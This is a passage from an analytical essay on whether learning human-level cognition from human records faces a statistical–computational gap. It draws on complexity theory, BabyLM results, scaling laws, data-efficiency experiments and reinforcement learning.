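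But we can infer almost nothing about how unlikely each step was from when it happened. The economist Robin Hanson compared the steps to locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. Among people who succeed, a lock that would normally take a million years takes about as long on average as one that would normally take ten hours. The gap argument requires only one very unlikely step, as long as that step is indispensable.

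### The missing distribution

A statistical–computational gap is defined only for a stated distribution of data. In planted clique, for example, coin tosses determine the graph's edges, the hidden set is chosen at random, and the size n can grow. Nobody has provided anything comparable for cognition. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that general intelligence has no definite meaning without a distribution of tasks, a way to score performance and a resource budget. He also rejects "human-level" as a standard, because people differ too much and no agreed set of tasks exists.

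Another difficulty is that, for any single fixed target, some fast learner succeeds by ignoring the data and printing the right program. Cryptographers avoid this by choosing the key at random, so that nobody can build it into an algorithm in advance. They can then ask how often an attack succeeds over all keys. For human cognition, it is unclear what should be chosen at random.

A defender of the argument can replace the mathematical limit with a concrete prediction. One such prediction is that no training method discovered this century will use existing records and fewer than 10³⁵ operations to produce a system that experts cannot distinguish from a person in long conversations. This is a meaningful claim, and cryptographers make similar ones about AES with a fixed key length. But cryptographers can define exactly what an attacker has to do, and they have spent decades looking for attacks.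 The evidence for gaps in planted clique and sparse PCA does not transfer to the prediction about cognition, because low-degree calculations and reductions both start from an explicit distribution, which the prediction lacks.

Suitable preferences are also easier to build into a learner when it has a single structured target. Guerzhoy's example is convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images. A defender of the argument has to claim that no one will find a comparable design for human behaviour, which is partly a prediction about research.

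### Skills that come in useful parts

In problems with large gaps, partial solutions tend to provide little or no signal. If a label is the parity of six random bits, knowing five of them does not help to predict it. Cognitive skills, by contrast, seem useful even when partly developed. Children use single words before sentences and count before they multiply, and animals get by with some of the abilities that humans have. Evolution through small mutations also depends on such partial benefits. If a creature's success changed as unpredictably with its genes as a cipher's output changes with its key, small improvements could not accumulate.

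Practical experience supports the same conclusion. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while encryption remains unbroken. Cryptographers design ciphers so that a nearly correct key is useless, but there is no obvious reason why thinking should have this property.

A defender can reply that skills come in useful parts only for a learner that already has the inherited core. A child's progress from words to sentences shows how a human brain acquires language, but not how hard it would be to find a brain's design from records. Squark's post describes how such a core could have evolved. It divides human intelligence into an easy module, which natural selection could improve gradually, and a hard one, which appeared by luck. In this account, the easy module worked with a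 crude substitute until the hard one appeared, and selection then rapidly adapted the rest of the brain to the hard module. This fits the evidence that our ancestors passed at most one hard step after they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees.

This reply weakens the argument, which now places only a particular component of cognition in a gap, rather than cognition as a whole. That component must be indispensable and give no useful signal until it is complete, and nobody has identified one. Squark's crude substitute also already does part of what the hard module does. If small changes could turn the substitute into the full module, selection or a learner could have reached it gradually. The argument works only if they could not, and nothing in the evolutionary record shows that. Squark was not very confident about where the hard step lay, and one commenter suggested that it must have come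 before chimpanzees, which already have self-awareness and solve problems.

### Other programs that behave in the same way

To imitate human cognition, a learner can use any program that behaves enough like the one evolution found, even if it works quite differently. Imitation therefore differs from the problem that Rich and her colleagues studied, in which a scientist has to identify the actual cognitive process. Two processes may be indistinguishable from outside, which makes the actual one harder to identify but does not matter for imitation. Similarly, in learning theory, finding a rule of a prescribed form can be NP-hard even when a fast learner can predict well with a rule of another form.

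Approximation helps too. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues that an intelligent system rarely has to solve a hard problem exactly and in every case, though he is answering a different claim, that computational complexity will keep AI from far surpassing humans. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. A wide range of behaviour also counts as human-level, because people make mistakes and differ from one another.

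The gap argument already allows for equivalent programs, since it claims that feasible learners fail to find any of them. This claim is coherent, because no feasible learner can predict a secure pseudorandom function even slightly better than chance, whatever form the learner's program takes. A defender can say that the missing core of cognition is hard to learn in the same way.

But a pseudorandom function is designed to have this protection. Each acceptable alternative to the human mind gives learners another way to succeed, and the argument requires that they find none of them. To make the claim convincing, someone would have to show that any program with human-level behaviour could be used to solve another problem believed to be hard, in a reduction like those for sparse PCA. Nobody has found such a reduction for cognition, and it is hard to see how to begin without a stated distribution.

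### More data and different data

A gap also depends on the amount and kind of data a learner has. Extra samples close the gap in sparse PCA, and knowing a few members of a planted clique can make the rest easy to find. Records of human behaviour contain many such aids, including textbooks and worked solutions that show steps between a question and its answer. A system can also ask people questions or carry out experiments instead of relying on existing records.

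A defender has two answers. First, some gaps are too wide for any feasible supply of data. For pseudorandom functions and the layered Gaussians, no polynomial number of examples is enough. Even a modest gap could be too wide in practice. If unlimited search needed 6.2 billion tokens, one for each bit of the genome, a fast learner that needed the square of that number would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ tokens, more than two million times the corpus of 15 trillion.

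The other answer is that written steps may be too far apart. People can write down the lines of a calculation, but they cannot report how they recognised a face or why a promising idea came to mind. If the hard part of thinking happens between the steps people can describe, textbooks do not contain it, just as a hidden parity stays hard to find when the running totals are too far apart.

These answers are reasonable, but they limit the conclusion to records of behaviour. Brain recordings could reveal some of the missing steps. The genome is already available as a computer file, though nobody can simulate how it builds a brain. One commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design* points out that, however lucky evolution was, embryos now reliably develop into thinking beings. Researchers can study that process without repeating the search that produced it. Squark similarly concluded in the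 original post that if finding the program from scratch is intractable, people will have to reverse-engineer the brain.

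## What learning curves and data needs show

Learning curves plot a learner's performance against training time or data. They offer a way to test the claim that no feasible learner can find human-level cognition in existing records. In the hard regime of sparse PCA, for example, a fast learner stays near chance however long it runs. It succeeds once it has enough samples or is given a few of the relevant coordinates.

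A flat curve can also mean that the data don't contain the answer. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the ability is not in a gap.

| Change | Answer in the data but hard to find | Answer not in the data | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training on the same data | No progress | No progress | Progress |
| More data of the same kind | Success above the computational threshold | Success once the data settle the answer | Further progress |
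| A hint that unlimited search could have worked out from the same data | Sudden success | No such hint exists | Faster progress |

Success with more data therefore doesn't show whether the obstacle was computation or information. A flat curve after short training is also weak evidence, because networks learning a parity make hidden progress while their loss barely moves.

Sudden gains can come from the scoring alone. Suppose an answer counts only if all of its 20 tokens are right. As accuracy on single tokens rises from 80% to 90% and then 98%, the share of correct answers rises from 1% to 12% and then 67%. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities arise this way.

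### Smooth averages over many skills

Most published curves show a model's average loss over all tokens. Researchers summarise them with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the loss from the size of the model, the amount of data or the computation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models of four sizes on the same 200 million tokens of web text and fitted the law

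loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) in billions. One unit of loss is about 1.44 bits per token. The formula gives 3.60 for 300 million parameters, 3.47 for 1.4 billion, and 3.43 in the limit of unlimited size. A more general law in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) identifies whether computation, data or model size is limiting a training run, and gives the most efficient combinations of computation and data.

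Such smooth curves are compatible with sudden thresholds, because an average can be smooth even if every skill arrives in a single step. Suppose the i-th most often needed skill affects a share of tokens proportional to 1/i², and a learner acquires each skill all at once after meeting it a fixed number of times. With 100 times as much data, it acquires 10 times as many skills. The skills beyond the i-th together affect a share of tokens proportional to about 1/i, so the loss from missing skills falls by a factor of 10. The loss therefore follows a smooth power law in the amount of data. In 2023, Eric Michaud and three colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind for scaling laws.

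A skill that the learner never acquires is even harder to see in the average. If lacking it adds 5 units of loss on one token in 1,000, the average rises by 0.005. In repeated runs, the estimated limits of Kim and colleagues' laws varied by up to 0.02, so nobody could detect the missing skill from the loss, and evidence for a gap has to come from tests of particular skills.

### Tests of particular skills

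The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, provides many such tests. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, roughly the range children hear. The models are scored on several benchmarks, including BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

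In 2025 the organisers also collected scores from intermediate stages of training. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that BLiMP scores rose with the number of training words. Another test measured how well models' preferences for the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed" matched people's. Those scores did not change for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to rise. These counts include repetitions, because models could go through their text up to ten times. In the smaller track, any gain after the first 10 million words must have come from more computation on the same text. A plateau that ends with more computation on the same text is a sign of slow learning rather than a statistical–computational gap.

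Another sudden gain, which takes far more text, comes when a transformer develops induction heads. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, which helps the model learn from examples in its prompt. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That does not establish a gap either, since other fast methods might need much less text.

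Question formation comes closer to the pattern of a gap. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. A simpler rule, moving the first "is", would produce "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews experiments in which models trained on 10 million words were hardly better than chance at forming questions, and models trained on 50 million words were no better. Children have adult-like syntax by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Large language models form such questions easily, but they train on vastly more text.

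Many linguists would attribute the failure to missing information. According to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, what children hear is compatible with infinitely many grammars, so inborn constraints must exclude most of them. For there to be a gap instead, unlimited search would have to be able to find the right grammar from the same speech. Some evidence suggests it could. In 2011 Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier compared candidate grammars by their simplicity and their fit to speech addressed to one child, and a grammar with nested phrases did best. But the researchers supplied the candidates, which is a large hint. Question formation is therefore a plausible example of a small gap at the amount of speech a child hears, though nobody has shown that every fast learner must fail at it.

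Some flat scores probably reflect missing information. For *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of speech recorded around young children in 20 families. A GPT-2 model trained on one family's transcripts, 142,000 tokens on average, scored 55% on a grammar test, and one trained on all 2.8 million tokens scored 67%. Both scored 50% on basic world knowledge, the same as guessing. The transcripts omit everything the children saw and touched, and 2.8 million tokens is only a few percent of what a child may hear by the age of five.

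### A child's words and a model's tokens

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates how much language people encounter. The table combines Frank's figures with the size of Llama 3's training data.

| Learner | Words or tokens | Relative to 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 0.1 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 1 |
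| 20-year-old who hears little and does not read | 30 million | 0.5 |
| 20-year-old who hears and reads a lot | 400 million | 7 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion | 8,000 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1 trillion | 17,000 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 250,000 |

Tokens are on average a little shorter than words, so the last three ratios are slightly too high. They also overstate the data needed for any one ability, because the large models also learn medicine, law and dozens of languages. For grammar, the difference may be much smaller. The best BabyLM model in Bazin and colleagues' review scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with about 90% for individual people. If every tenfold increase in data kept removing about a quarter of the errors, a model would reach 90% after a little over a billion words, about 25 times what a five-year-old has heard.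 This estimate is weak because it relies on two data points, and it would not apply to question formation, where more data made no difference in this range.

In 2026, the BabyLM competition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese to its two English tracks (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Yang, Zhu and colleagues (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026) report the standings in the smaller English track on 8 September. Their own model led with an average of 42.25 over nine measures, and the best entry from another team averaged 41.80. Leading models scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP. On questions about everyday physical actions, they scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%.

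The 81% on BLiMP came from the 2024 competition, which did not limit how many times a model could go through its text, whereas the current limit is ten. The limit probably explains part of the lower scores, since the organisers saw in 2024 that more repetitions helped. But the 2024 model also used text from outside the standard collection, so the comparison is not exact.

Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, ranked first in the multilingual track when they submitted, 11 points above their baseline, partly because they trained on text that a large language model had summarised and translated. Their model was trained on few words, but those words contained the results of a much larger training run.

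### Two explanations for the difference

Language models may be using extra data to save computation, as diagonal thresholding does in sparse PCA. If so, they are on the easy side of a gap, and a slower method could learn as much from less text. Alternatively, people may need less data because they inherit better assumptions about language and the world. Frank also considers sensory experience and social interaction as explanations. The style of speech children hear, at least, seems to matter little for learning grammar, since GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of conversations with children as after training on the same amount of Wikipedia.

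The amounts of computation are consistent with the first explanation. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for simulating a brain's neurons. At that rate, five years of a child's brain activity amounts to about 10²² to 10²⁵ operations. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a standard BabyLM model with 120 million parameters that processes 1.6 billion tokens, including repetitions, uses about 10¹⁸ operations. Most of a child's brain activity has nothing to do with language, but even a thousandth of it would be more than the model uses.

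The kinds of errors language models make support the idea that children inherit assumptions about language. When training examples fit both a word-order rule and a rule about sentence structure, most BabyLM models follow the word-order rule. Children reliably learn structural rules, so they seem to start with different preferences. This is compatible with a computational explanation, because evolution may have used computation to find the assumptions that children inherit.

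### Spending computation to save data

If models are saving computation, more computation should let them learn from less text. This also matters in practice, because web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for training roughly quadruples each year.

Kim and colleagues tested this idea on their 200 million tokens. Repeating the text or enlarging the model helped only up to a point. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it fitted chance patterns in the training text. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training, solved this problem. The largest models needed over 30 times the usual weight decay.

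They then trained several models independently and averaged their predictions. As they added more models of 300 million parameters each, the loss approached 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen for large groups. A single model's loss approached 3.43 as its size grew, and three models together were enough to beat that limit. They estimated that increasing both the number and the size of the models could match the standard method trained on 5.17 times as much data. One small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage, so the extra computation is needed mainly during training.

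Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with a model of 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens. Their method saves many versions of the model during training and teaches each new one partly from the version before it. It then combines their predictions, with weights chosen by testing on unseen text. This resembles, on a small and practical scale, the unlimited learner that averages the forecasts of all programs. The method matched a standard model given 12.9 times as much data, but with diminishing returns. With 256 total passes through the text, an ordinary group of eight models reached a data factor of about 10, and the new method reached about 12. Increasing the passes to 960 raised the new method's factor by less than one. The 12.9 and the 5.17 were measured against different standard models, so they are not directly comparable.

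Another way to use computation is to rewrite the training text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) found that generating 32 paraphrases of each document was worth having 1.48 times as much data. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document follows from what came before raised the factor to 1.80. The rewrites came from Llama 3.1 8B, which had been trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the improvement may come from information that was not in the original text. The researchers expect that a generator trained only on the original text would also help, given enough computation, but they lacked the resources to train one.

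These experiments show that standard training uses data to save computation. But the factors are at most about 13, while the ratio of Llama 3's tokens to a child's words is 250,000. The remaining difference could reflect inherited assumptions, the larger range of things that models learn, or a search that nobody knows how to perform. The limits that Kim and colleagues calculated do not settle this, because they apply to particular training methods, and each better method lowered them. Nobody knows what loss an unlimited search could reach on the same text.

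### Reinforcement learning as search

When rewards are rare, reinforcement learning resembles the search for a planted structure. As with guesses at a hidden parity, an almost correct attempt gets the same zero reward as a completely wrong one, so the learner has to keep trying until an attempt succeeds. Zhao similarly points out that a failed test shows that a program is wrong but not where or why, while a model that trains on existing programs gets feedback on every token.

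Pretraining on human text makes success much more likely. Suppose a task has a single correct answer of 50 tokens. The table shows how many attempts a model needs on average if it gives each correct token the same probability.

| Probability of each correct token | Attempts for one success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 (uniform guessing from a typical vocabulary) | 10²³⁵ |
| 0.5 | 10¹⁵ |
| 0.8 | 70,000 |
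| 0.9 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 13 |

Most real tasks have many acceptable answers, so the true numbers are lower, but pretraining has a similar effect. At a probability of 0.5 per token, a written solution gives 50 bits of information and replaces about 10¹⁵ attempts. Human text contains a huge number of such solutions, and pretraining makes similar steps likely. Reinforcement learning can then select and strengthen the attempts that work. Zhao notes that reinforcement learning's successes in mathematics and programming have all started from pretrained models.

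Some systems do well without human examples. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go above human level entirely from games against itself. It received a reward only at the end of each game, but it won about half the time even as a beginner because its opponent was equally weak. A mathematician trying to prove a hard theorem has no such opponent, and random attempts essentially never succeed.

### The gap argument and the models of late 2026

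By late 2026, AI systems that had learned largely from human text had produced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, described by Fortnow and Gasarch, and proofs of VP ≠ VNP, reported by Aaronson. They also write and reorganise large programs. Qiushi Engine, an AI research system, read the literature, invented methods, ran experiments and analysed the results to produce Yang and colleagues' leading BabyLM model.

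A computer can check the results of all these tasks with a proof checker, a set of tests or a benchmark score. Models are weaker at open-ended tasks that have no quick check, such as deciding which research question is worth years of work. Zhao argues that progress is most predictable when every output can be verified immediately, and less predictable when feedback is noisy or indirect.

These achievements rule out the broadest version of the gap argument. Language, programming and advanced mathematics are large parts of human-level cognition, and feasible learners have acquired them from human records. Although the systems also learned from automatic checks, which are not part of those records, they are still feasible learners in the sense of the argument. A proof checker is a program, so a learner could compute its verdicts itself, and using one only adds computation. Feedback from human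 judges is different because it adds new data.

The evidence still allows a narrower hypothesis, that some component of open-ended thinking lies in a gap. Weak performance on open-ended tasks is not strong evidence for it, because learners also get little feedback on those tasks, and written records may contain too little information about good judgment. Steady improvement across model generations would count against the hypothesis. Supporting it would require a skill on which performance stays near chance as models, data and training time increase, and evidence that existing records contain enough information to determine that skill.

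A gap could also exist only for child-sized data. Fifty million words may contain enough information for adult grammar, but no feasible learner could extract it without the assumptions that children inherit. The results on question formation fit this view, though they could also reflect missing information or the limits of current training methods. A useful test would be to build a general preference for nested phrases into a model. If the model then learned to form questions from the same 50 million words, the obstacle would have been its starting assumptions or its method of search.
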